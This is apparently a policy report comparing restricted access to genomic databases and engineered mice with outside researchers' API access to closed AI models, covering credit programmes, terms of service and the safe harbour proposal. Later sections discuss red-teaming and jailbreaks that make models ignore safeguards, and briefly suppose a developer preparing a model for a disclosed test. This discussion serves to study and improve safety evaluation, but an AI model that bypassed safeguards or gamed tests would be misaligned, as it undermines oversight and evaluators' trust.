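| Incyte, mid-1990s | $20 million to $25 million each from Upjohn and Pfizer, including purchases of Incyte stock | Access only through collaboration with a paying subscriber |
| Merck Gene Index, from 1994 | Under $10 million from Merck, nothing from users | Free, with no conditions |
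| SNP Consortium, from 1999 | $3 million from each of ten founding companies, nothing from users | Free, with no conditions |
| Celera, 2001 | $5 million to $15 million a year | One million letters a week free, or a subscription |

HGS gave academic scientists free access, but those who wanted sequences it had not yet published had to grant it an exclusive licence to develop any resulting product. The database manager could record and monitor each query, so the company could see what its academic users were working on. Researchers at other companies could not use the database. HGS and SmithKline later loosened this policy, and by mid-1996 four more drug companies had agreed to pay them a total of at least $140 million for access.

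In September 1994 Merck, a competitor of SmithKline, announced that it would pay Washington University in St Louis to produce ESTs and release them immediately, without giving Merck early access. The first 15,000 sequences came out in February 1995. By the autumn of 1996, BioWorld reported, the project had deposited 366,592 sequences representing about 50,000 genes and accounted for more than three-quarters of the human gene sequences in public databases.

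Merck could afford to give sequences away because it sold drugs, mostly small molecules that it could patent whether or not the genes were patented. Eisenberg notes that what one firm uses as a research tool may be what another sells. Designing a drug required knowing what the relevant genes did, and Merck thought university scientists were better placed to find out. The project was also cheap because Washington University already had publicly funded sequencing equipment.

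Merck also had a competitive motive. It had entered genomics late, and its releases could block rivals' patents, as the public project's daily deposits later did. Merges (2004), in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*, calls this a "property-preempting investment", meaning money a firm spends on putting something in the public domain so that nobody else can own it. In BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994), several of Merck's competitors dismissed the move as too late to do them serious harm.

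When Merck published its gene sequences, HGS and Incyte had already filed patent applications that might cover some of them. Seven of Incyte's first eight subscribers joined after Merck's announcement, presumably because private databases were still larger and came with better software. Merck's data did more for researchers without a subscription, who could now work on thousands of genes without promising anyone the rights to what they found.

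The SNP Consortium applied the same idea to single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are common single-letter variants. Companies had begun applying for patents on SNPs in the late 1990s, and drug developers feared that they would need a separate licence for every patented variant in a gene they wanted to study. According to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, they could contribute a few million dollars to a joint project or spend tens of millions collecting variants alone.

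Ten companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and SmithKline Beecham, chose a joint project, the SNP Consortium, in 1999. The consortium's *Program Summary* (1999) gives a two-year budget of $44 million, of which the Wellcome Trust supplied $14 million. The target was 300,000 SNPs, at least half of them mapped to a position in the genome. Members would get the results at the same time as everyone else. According to Merges, the consortium eventually released 1.8 million SNPs.

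The consortium mapped each SNP before releasing it, because an unmapped SNP might have helped a rival to complete and patent its own discovery. In the meantime, it filed a patent application to establish the date of its discovery. Once it had mapped the SNP, it gave up its right to a patent and published the application, so that no later applicant could claim the discovery. The disadvantage of the delay, Eisenberg notes, was that scientists who needed a SNP urgently might still have to buy it from a private collection.

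Members also wanted public data because they hoped to develop drugs that suited people with particular variants. They expected regulators to have more confidence in a genetic test if outside scientists could check the variants it relied on. Frontier AI developers could have a similar interest in paying jointly for safety tests that regulators and customers would trust. This would not give them a reason to open their models, because they sell those models, as Incyte sold its sequences.

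### Myriad and the meaning of BRCA variants

A company can also acquire a private database as a by-product of selling something else. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which harmful inherited variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It began selling a test for these variants in 1996 and used its patents to stop other American laboratories, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, from offering their own. By 2013 the full test cost more than $3,000.

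Because nearly every American BRCA test went through Myriad, the company saw far more variants than anyone else. A laboratory with only a few cases often cannot interpret a rare variant and reports it as a "variant of uncertain significance". If the same variant turns up in many families, the laboratory can check whether the relatives who carry it are the ones who develop cancer. Myriad said that only about 3 per cent of its tests gave an uncertain result, while European laboratories commonly reported nearer 20 per cent. Differences in patients and definitions may explain some of that gap, but Myriad's larger collection of cases was an advantage.

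Myriad contributed variants to the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database hosted by NHGRI, until 2004. After that, patients still received their own results, but other laboratories could no longer see the new evidence behind Myriad's classifications. A patent expires after about 20 years, whereas trade secret protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

On 13 June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it. Companies could still patent complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version of a gene without its non-coding parts. Competitors announced BRCA tests almost at once, including one priced at $995. Myriad sued several of these competitors under its remaining patent claims, but an appeals court ruled against Myriad in December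 2014.

The Supreme Court's decision did not give anyone access to Myriad's data, which were not at issue in the case. A new competitor could legally sequence a patient's BRCA genes but had less evidence than Myriad for interpreting them. A patient might therefore pay less for a competitor's test but be more likely to get a result her doctor could not use.

Clinicians partly got around this by sharing the reports Myriad had sent to thousands of doctors and patients. Each report gave the company's classification of any notable variant. Robert Nussbaum, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, led the Sharing Clinical Reports Project, which asked clinics to remove patients' names from these reports and send in the results. The project passed them to ClinVar, a free NIH archive that opened in 2013, where laboratories record which variants they consider harmful and why. ClinVar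 also shows where laboratories disagree, so they can compare their evidence. ENIGMA, an international group of BRCA specialists, reviews the evidence and publishes its own classifications there.

The clinicians could recover Myriad's conclusions but not the family histories that supported them, and they had to repeat a lot of work the company had already done. Researchers who study a closed AI model can similarly pool its answers, but not the internal tests the developer never released. Myriad was submitting classifications to ClinVar by 2023, almost two decades after it stopped sharing.

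### When a database changes owners

People who give DNA to a company, and researchers who rely on its data, may find that the company has a new owner a few years later. deCODE genetics began in Reykjavik in 1996 to search for disease genes in Iceland's small and well-documented population. In 1998 Iceland's parliament authorised a central database of the nation's health records, and in 2000 the government gave deCODE an exclusive licence to build and run it. The law included everyone who did not opt out, and about 20,000 people opted out. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld a woman's objection to the transfer of her dead father's records, and deCODE never built the database.

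The Icelandic start-up relied instead on volunteers who had consented to research, eventually some 140,000. It filed for bankruptcy in the United States in November 2009, and investors bought the business early in 2010. In December 2012 the Californian drug company Amgen agreed to buy it for $415 million, a deal that gave Amgen control of the company to which the volunteers had given their DNA.

Under Amgen, deCODE continued to publish and work with outside scientists. Icelandic law and consent forms still limited what deCODE could do with volunteers' data. Outside scientists' access was less protected, because they generally reached individual records by collaborating with deCODE, and a new owner could choose different collaborators or none.

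The sale of 23andMe, an American company that sold DNA tests by post, attracted much more opposition. The company had about 15 million customers, most of whom had agreed to let it use their data for research. Outside access to that research depended partly on money. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million and became 23andMe's exclusive partner for discovering drug targets, initially for four years. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. Its privacy statement allowed it to sell customers' data in a bankruptcy, but would still apply to the data after the sale.

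More than two dozen states went to court in June 2025, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's explicit consent before it could sell their genetic data. The drug company Regeneron had won the first auction with a $256 million offer. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit founded by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, then outbid Regeneron in a further round with an offer of $305 million. A judge approved the sale on 27 June. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data, so the research database TTAM acquired was smaller than it had been.

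TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time. It also agreed not to transfer genetic data in a later bankruptcy or change of control unless the next owner adopted the same policies. An AI company could similarly promise its outside evaluators that their access to a model would continue after a sale.

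## What access restrictions did to genomics research

Scientists who could not pay for Celera's data, or would not accept its terms, had to wait for the public version or work on something else. Economists have since estimated how much research this prevented by tracking genes as they moved from Celera's terms into the public domain. They have also studied gene patents and restrictions on the use of genetically engineered mice. The results suggest that restrictions do the most damage when researchers have to negotiate before they can start work.

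### Research on Celera's genes

Celera's 2001 draft contained 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6 per cent of all known human genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Until the public project sequenced a gene, researchers could get it only on Celera's terms, which banned redistribution and required a licence for commercial use. Both sides broke DNA into fragments at random before reading it, so which side sequenced a gene first depended partly on luck, and this gave Williams something close to a natural experiment.

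She compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project released in 2001, and followed both groups until 2009. Her main source was Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of links between genes and human traits, including diseases. For each gene, she counted the papers OMIM cited and noted whether OMIM listed a link to any trait, and how certain that link was. She also checked whether any laboratory in the GeneTests.org directory offered a diagnostic test that used the gene.

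The gene RAX2 shows how the scoring worked. Celera never controlled it, and it appeared in the public database in 2001, so it belonged to the comparison group. OMIM first listed it in 2006, citing a 2004 paper that linked it to the eye diseases age-related macular degeneration and cone-rod dystrophy. By 2009 OMIM classed both links as certain, and several laboratories offered a test for macular degeneration. Williams therefore recorded one paper, a certain link and a test in use. One paper was below the comparison group's average, but only about one gene in 14 in that group had a certain link and one in 19 had a test.

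Celera's genes did worse on every measure. The last column of the table shows the shortfall as a share of the average for all human genes, after Williams adjusted for earlier research on each gene.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Adjusted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 35% |
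| A certain link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

Before any adjustment, the gap amounts to about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing diagnostic tests.

### Whether Celera's genes were less promising

Those raw totals probably overstate the damage. Part of the public project had focused on genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes that Celera sequenced first may have been less interesting. To check this, Williams counted the papers on each gene from 1970 to 2000 and found that Celera's genes had fewer, even compared with other genes sequenced in 2001.

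When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the gap in later publications fell from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33, so more than half of the original gap could reflect how popular the genes already were. The gap in tentative links hardly changed. She estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent overall, a fair middle range for adjusted estimates of 15 to 35 per cent.

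Old papers don't capture everything scientists knew about a gene, so she also compared research on the same gene over time. Research on Celera's genes increased in the first year after the public project released them and stayed higher, which suggests that the genes were not simply uninteresting. While a gene was under Celera's terms, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, a large drop compared with the average of 0.24 for all genes. The gene was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a tentative link to a trait. There was no brief burst of papers on release, as there would have been if researchers had been holding back finished work.

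Release also put these genes into the public databases that scientists already searched, so some of the increase may have come from convenience rather than from the end of the contract. Celera's terms had still caused the earlier inconvenience, because their ban on redistribution kept the genes out of those databases. But if a company dropped its fees and kept its data on a separate website, the benefit might be smaller.

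Williams's last test compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which year a gene came out, so the public project does not seem to have picked the better ones first. Within a few years, scientists were publishing at about the same rate on both groups. But genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a tentative link to a trait through the end of the data, though the difference was statistically significant only in some years. The results are consistent with a simple explanation, that an extra year under Celera's terms put research a year behind and it never caught up.

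The effect lasted surprisingly long for such a short restriction. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the study, offers one explanation: discoveries about a gene may become cheaper as knowledge of it accumulates. If so, a scientist choosing a project in 2004 would have had good reason to prefer a gene that others had been studying since 2001.

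### How the terms deterred researchers

In theory, Celera's terms need not have stopped any worthwhile research. Williams gives the example of the drug company Pfizer wanting to develop a diagnostic test based on one of Celera's genes. If the test is worth more than it costs to develop, the two companies should be able to agree on a licence that benefits both. They should also agree before Pfizer spends any money, because Pfizer can still walk away then and so can insist on a fair share.

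Celera seems to have negotiated most of its licences after the licensee had made its discovery. By then a company in Pfizer's position had already paid for the research and had little bargaining power. A company that expected this might not start the research. Early licences were unusual across chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where a study cited by Williams found that only 23 per cent of licensing agreements came before the research.

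Asking for a licence early was also risky, because Pfizer would have had to explain its idea to Celera, which was developing genetic tests itself and could have copied it. Celera could not avoid this problem by doing all the research in-house, because its scientists could not think of every use for its genes.

University scientists did not need a licence for non-commercial work, but some were unsure what they had agreed to. One told Williams that she did not know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to commercialise their results, and the line between academic and commercial research was often unclear. Unclear terms can therefore put people off even when access is free.

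The study cannot show how much research the world lost in total. A scientist who avoided one of Celera's genes may have studied a gene in the comparison group instead, which would widen the gap between the groups without reducing the overall number of discoveries. Surveys of academic biomedical researchers by John Walsh and colleagues, which Williams cites, suggest that scientists change projects when they cannot get the materials, data or software they need. In that case, the loss depends on how much worse the second project was than the first.

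### Why gene patents did less harm

Williams later asked a similar question about patents. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, matched the exact gene sequences claimed in US patent applications with later scientific research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them. Patented genes would therefore have attracted more research anyway, so a simple comparison with other genes would have hidden any harm from patents, whereas it had exaggerated the harm in Celera's case.

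Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, since applicants had thought both worth claiming. They also used the fact that some patent examiners grant more applications than others, so an applicant's chances depend partly on who handles the file. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

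This is surprising because patents last far longer than Celera's terms did. The most likely explanation is what researchers had to do before they could start work. The patent office publishes each patent's description of the invention, so anyone can read a patented sequence without asking permission. Scientists could study the gene and publish their results, and needed to consider a licence only if the patent holder objected or a product looked likely. By contrast, researchers had to accept a contract before they could see Celera's sequence, and they could not share it with colleagues who had not signed.

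Neither study tests this explanation directly, and other differences between the two sets of genes may have contributed. An average can also hide bad cases, such as Myriad's control of BRCA testing. Still, the two findings are a reason not to treat all intellectual property as one kind of barrier, because legal ownership of a gene mattered less, on average, than a contract that controlled who could see and share its sequence.

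### Who began using engineered mice

The gene studies count discoveries but do not identify who made them. Research on laboratory mice provides more evidence about this. From the 1980s, geneticists learned to engineer mice with particular genes added, deleted or switched off, which made it much easier to study cancer and other diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of these methods. One produced the "oncomouse", which has an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a single tissue or organ.

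Scientists who wanted to use these mice needed a licence from DuPont. They had to report their progress every year, accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product. Few institutions signed. In 1994 Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory at the University of Cologne created a mouse in which researchers could turn on a mutation at a chosen time and in a chosen type of cell. Rajewsky had never thought of patenting it, but according to The Scientist he had to fill in a DuPont form every time a colleague asked for one of the mice. A colleague who chose to engineer a new mouse instead needed at least 18 months and might still infringe DuPont's patents.

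In 1998 NIH negotiated an agreement with DuPont that let NIH-supported researchers use Cre-lox. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that hundreds of scientists had been waiting for it. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, gained the right to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice. A similar agreement on oncomice followed in 1999. Academic researchers needed only a simple, free licence, and DuPont gave up its claim on what they discovered.

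In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) measured what happened next. Every engineered mouse has a paper that first described it, and researchers who use the mouse normally cite that paper. The team counted the citations each year until 2006 to 130 papers on Cre-lox mice and oncomice, and to 2,041 papers on mice that DuPont did not control. Most of the comparison group were "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it, and the Jackson Laboratory supplied the mice at roughly the cost of production.

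After a two-year transition, annual citations to the DuPont-controlled mice were about 30 per cent higher than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years and 43 per cent after that, and it came mainly from newcomers. Citations rose by 38 per cent among senior authors who had never cited a given mouse, while the 13 per cent rise among those who had was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Citations from new institutions rose by 27 per cent, about twice the increase for institutions that had cited the mouse before.

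The newcomers also appear to have studied new subjects. Murray and colleagues looked at the keywords that a citation database assigned to each citing paper. Keywords not previously linked to a particular mouse became 26 per cent more common, but familiar ones did not increase. If easier access had only helped existing laboratories do more of the same work, the familiar keywords should have increased too.

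The two agreements had different effects, which helps to separate the effect of being able to obtain a mouse from the effect of being free to profit from it. The Jackson Laboratory had supplied oncomice without DuPont's permission since 1992, so the 1999 agreement mostly removed the legal risk of using them. Citations to oncomice papers then rose by 57 per cent in applied research journals, with no clear change in basic research journals. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to obtain. After the 1998 agreement, citations to Cre-lox papers more than doubled in basic research journals and did not change in applied ones. The study included only 28 Cre-lox papers, so the finding that citations rose is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

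The timing of the overall effect is also less clear than the headline figure suggests. Slides for *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a lecture by one of the team, include a version of the analysis that allows citations to the DuPont-controlled mice to follow their own long-term trend. In that version, the estimated immediate rise is smaller, at about 15 per cent, and only weakly significant, but it is followed by additional growth of about 5 per cent a year. Researchers apparently took up the mice gradually, which makes sense because experiments take time to plan and publish.

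*Of Mice and Academics* (2016), the final version of the study, found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements. Defenders of restrictive licences might argue that openness reduces the incentive to create new research tools, but this finding suggests that it did not do so in academic laboratories, which made many of the mice. It is weaker evidence about whether a company like DuPont would invest in the next method if it expected to give academics free use of it.

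"New" in this study means new to a particular mouse. A newcomer could be a famous professor at a wealthy university, so the results do not show that openness helped smaller institutions or poorer countries. Lists of a genomic archive's users can fill part of that gap, but they leave out anyone who never applied. If an archive has few users in a country, the cause might be refusals by a data access committee, a shortage of computing power or a lack of interest. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare the archive with a similar resource that had always been easy to get, as the knock-out mice were.

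### Measuring access by the risks that evaluators find

These studies measured papers, genetic links, diagnostic tests and citations. Safety evaluations are meant to detect risks, and more publications do not necessarily mean better detection. One report of a serious flaw before a model's release could be more useful than dozens of papers afterwards, and ten teams that find the same flaw add little to what the first team found. Counts of flaws are also hard to interpret, because when evaluators find none, the model may be safe or they may have lacked the access to find its flaws. Williams's figure of 20 to 30 per cent is therefore not a valid estimate of how many risks go undetected when AI companies restrict access.

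The evidence on how researchers respond to restrictions is more useful. The result of a black-box test depends on which inputs the evaluators try, so a company should want evaluators with varied ideas. The mouse study is good evidence that simpler access terms bring in new people who work on new subjects. Newcomers to AI testing, or at least the first few teams, seem likely to find flaws that established evaluators miss, but the study does not show this.

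Having to negotiate access could deter evaluators, much as it deterred users of Celera's genes. An evaluator who asks for special access may have to describe a planned test to the model's developer. The developer could then prepare the model for that test, just as Celera could have copied a customer's idea. Standard terms would reduce this risk, especially if they also spelled out ordinary permissions, such as whether an evaluator may share results with students and colleagues.

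Gene patents did little measurable harm to research on average, so an AI company may be able to keep its legal rights over a model without discouraging tests of it, provided that evaluators can get adequate access. However, this applies only to legal ownership. A closed model's weights are secret, unlike a patented gene sequence, which is public. In that respect, a closed model is much closer to Celera's database.

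Substitution probably does more harm in AI safety than in genomics. A geneticist who could not use one gene might have found another that was nearly as interesting. An evaluator who cannot get access to a closed frontier model can study one with downloadable weights, but the closed models are usually more capable and may pose risks that the others do not. The evaluator would keep publishing, so a count of AI safety papers would not show that the models most in need of testing were getting less of it.

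Delay may also matter more for AI models than it did for genes. Human genes could still be studied after Celera's terms ended, yet research on them lagged for years. AI developers often replace a model within months. An evaluator who gets access a year late can still learn things that help in testing later models, but can no longer affect the decision to release that one.

Companies could measure the effect of access on detection more directly. They could train a model to have several known flaws, give teams of similar skill different levels of access, and count the flaws each team found and the false alarms it raised. Repeating this with different models and teams would show which kinds of access were worth the security risk and the cost. The main weakness is that deliberately planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

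## Researcher access to models through an API

Most outsiders who study a closed frontier model do so as ordinary customers. They open an account, accept the company's terms and send questions through the same API that software firms use. They can start quickly because nobody has to approve their project. However, many safety tests violate those terms, and the company can close the account of anyone who runs one.

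### From an account to a published result

A doctoral student might want to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Zulu than in English. The project is realistic, since *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists weaknesses in less-resourced languages among the flaws that outsiders have found in released models.

A researcher first needs an account, which she can open only if the company serves her country. She pays for what she uses unless she has research credits, and rate limits cap how many requests she can send in a given time. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers on the free tier must register a payment card before they can ask for higher limits, even if credits will cover the whole bill. She can't use a colleague's login to get round the limits, because OpenAI's contract with API customers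 forbids sharing logins.

She then sends the same requests in both languages and counts the refusals. As Longpre and colleagues point out, she can't easily tell whether a filter blocked her question, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut off the reply. If the filter works well only in English, she might conclude that the model's safety training is worse in Zulu when only the filter is worse.

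The API returns text and sometimes a little more data. In early 2024, for example, OpenAI's API also returned scores for the five most likely next pieces of text. An older version of Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* page advertised log-probabilities and fine-tuning to researchers. Tech Dev Notes' June 2026 copy of the page (*pages/gemini-for-research.txt*, 2026) mentions neither, though Google may still offer them. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that researchers often could not get the base model (the version before safety training) or study the filters separately.

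She can print the model's answers when she writes up her results, since OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of outputs. She should also record the exact model version and the dates of her tests. Another team may get different answers later, even from a model with the same name, if the company has changed the filters around it.

### Free credits for researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all subsidise some researchers. The table gives the most recent terms for each programme.

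| Programme | Date of terms | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | February 2025, with an undated FAQ | Researchers at academic, research or non-profit organisations who study safety or social effects | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Undated | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | API credits, amount not stated |
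| Google Gemini Academic Program | June 2026 | Academic staff and PhD students in supported countries | API credits, amount not stated, and higher rate limits |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Second half of 2026 | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project |
| OpenAI ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | July 2026, with a new round in November | Faculty and postdocs in seven scientific fields who have published in the past three years | Free use of ChatGPT's advanced features |

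The largest published offers are for scientists who use AI as a tool. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme will start with 10,000 users and is part of a $250 million initiative. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in addition to the credits in the table. By comparison, researchers who want to study the risks of OpenAI's models can request $1,000 in credits, which would cover little of a large test. They can apply again when the credits run out, but OpenAI will not extend credits that expire.

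Anthropic also supports safety research through a fellowship that provides funding and mentors. It reports having had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65 per cent of whom have published work from their fellowship. The fellows study questions that Anthropic prioritises, so the programme increases the amount of safety research but does not make it much more independent.

None of the credit programmes in the table advertises deeper access to a model. According to Anthropic's help page for AI for Science, non-public models are only for a very limited number of partners who test them before release. The programme also excludes fine-tuning, which Anthropic offered only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service. Biologists and chemists in the programme have to use the Opus models because Anthropic's Fable models, though public, block professional questions about biology and drug development.

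Applications can take a long time. OpenAI reviews them in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants get their credits four to six weeks after the review. Someone who just misses the March review could wait more than four months for credits, by which time OpenAI may have released a new model. Google reviews applications monthly, as does Anthropic's AI for Science programme, but Anthropic does not reply individually to people it turns down. In a post on Google's developer forum, *How Can I Follow Up on a Gemini Academic Program Application?*, a PhD student said they could find no way to check on an application or contact the people handling it.

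### Terms that can stop a safety test

Safety researchers often practise red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. They commonly look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates OpenAI's newer contract to 1 January 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain a ban similar to the one in OpenAI's May 2025 contract.

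Joining a research programme does not remove these restrictions. OpenAI lists red-teaming among the subjects it wants to fund, yet requires participants to follow its usual policies. If it suspends them by mistake, they can appeal through the help centre. Anthropic's AI for Science page says that red-teamers get no exemption and that staff take action when an organisation's rate of violations reaches a threshold. A laboratory that only does red-teaming would presumably reach that threshold much sooner than a business with a few customers who violate the policies.

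Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney had suspended the most accounts. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars, and companies may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

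Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the people involved, so their paper doesn't show how common suspensions were. They also describe subtler effects, based on informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers chose milder attacks than the ones they thought most important, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. These conversations didn't include anyone the terms had deterred entirely, so they may understate the problem.

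Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also forbid customers to "reverse engineer" its services or use them to train competing AI models, and OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. These terms are unlikely to affect the student comparing Zulu with English. They are a bigger problem for a university group that trains a small model on a commercial model's answers to see which faults it inherits, because the group has to guess whether the company would regard the small model as a competitor.

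Many of these rules exist for good reasons. A company that receives 500 requests for help with a nerve agent can't tell from the text whether they come from a researcher or a terrorist. Longpre and colleagues accept this, and in their proposal they try to protect researchers without giving up control over misuse.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise researchers who test a system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two such promises, one not to sue these researchers and the other not to suspend their accounts.

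Under the *legal* safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms that forbid the research and treat the work as authorised under US computer-misuse law. Companies have used such laws against security researchers. In its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

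The *technical* safe harbour would protect accounts. The company would try not to penalise good-faith researchers, and it would give them a transparent way to appeal and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It also could not restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at their private data. They could test for any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or misinformation, as well as for conventional security flaws. Only governments, not companies, could protect researchers from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests of image generators because some of the images are illegal to produce.

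Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbour would not shield criminals who claim to be researchers, because its protection depends on a person's conduct. Someone who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud, or who never reports the jailbreak, has broken the conditions and can still be sued. For this to work, the company must not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's and Meta's policies gave the company that power in 2024.

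This answer is convincing for lawsuits, but less so for account suspensions. A court can examine someone's conduct a year later, whereas a company has to decide within seconds whether to answer a question about a pathogen, and can't take the answer back. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that protecting accounts may require checking researchers in advance, or at least reviewing suspensions afterwards. They suggest letting universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers and issue their API keys. The company could then trace misuse to the organisation responsible, and would no longer choose every researcher itself. Longpre and colleagues also want a public body to help select the organisations, because the company could otherwise choose only friendly ones.

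### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined. Anthropic was not one of the three, but it now has an appeals form and a separate form for reporting "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions. It also runs private bug bounties, which pay invited researchers to find flaws in its models.

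In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else sues. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that it also covers research on safety and unexpected behaviour. The framework covers most of the legal half of the proposal, and any company could copy it. But adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement lists no AI developer that has adopted it and contains no promise about suspended accounts.

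Anthropic has gone further in cybersecurity, where it checks people before relaxing its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, approved security professionals can use its models for work that the safeguards would otherwise block. The programme has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers tasks such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations can also apply to develop attacks for authorised tests.

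The programme shows that a company can give different customers different safeguards on the same model, which a technical safe harbour would also require. But it is for people who use Claude to test other systems, and it does not clearly permit researchers to attack Claude's own safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy also still applies in full. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes how researchers in 2024 had to choose between waiting for a reply from an access programme and risking the loss of their accounts. Red-teamers without an invitation still seem to face largely the same choice.

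### When a model version disappears

Other scientists can check a result about a gene years later because the sequence is still in GenBank. A result about a closed model is harder to check because the company may have withdrawn the version tested. Longpre and colleagues argue that rigorous research needs continued access to a fixed model. Harrington and Vermeulen add that most developers did not clearly explain what had changed between versions or when they had altered a filter.

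Google's research page shows how quickly the products change. The older version recommends Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. The June 2026 copy recommends Gemini 3 models, which have a limit of 1 million tokens. A researcher who had studied how Gemini behaves with very long documents could not repeat tests that used more than 1 million tokens on the newer models.

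Customers have little protection against such changes. Under the May 2025 contract, OpenAI must notify them if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they may then end the contract. Ending it lets a business switch suppliers but doesn't help a researcher who needs the old model.

Retiring a model also makes it harder to verify that a company has fixed a problem. If the student's Zulu prompts fail on the new version, the company may have improved its safety training or only blocked the prompts she published. She could investigate by trying new prompts on both versions, but only if the old one is still available.

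Companies shouldn't necessarily keep every old model on sale. Kembery and colleagues warn that people might use poorly protected older models to help break into newer ones. A better solution would be to keep retired versions, with their original filters, available to approved researchers for a fixed period. The company would pay for storage and some computing, but the public would not be exposed to an unsafe product for longer.

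### An API contract beside Celera's licence

Celera's 2001 terms for academics and today's API contracts both let a private owner control a resource while outsiders work on it. The table compares their main clauses.

| Clause | Celera's academic terms | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | One million letters a week free, or a subscription | Mostly payment by use; OpenAI can change prices after 14 days, Anthropic and Google after 30 |
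| Redistribution | Users could publish findings but could not pass the data to competing database companies | Users can generally publish outputs but cannot use them to train competing models |
| Permitted purpose | Any non-commercial research | Most lawful uses, including commercial ones, but no bypassing of safeguards |
| Withdrawal | *Science* held a full copy in case Celera broke the agreement | The company can suspend users or change its models, and no outsider holds a copy |

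Limits on redistribution mainly hurt computational biologists in Celera's case. They matter less for testing AI models, because an evaluator can usually support her findings by publishing the prompts, the answers and a count of failures.

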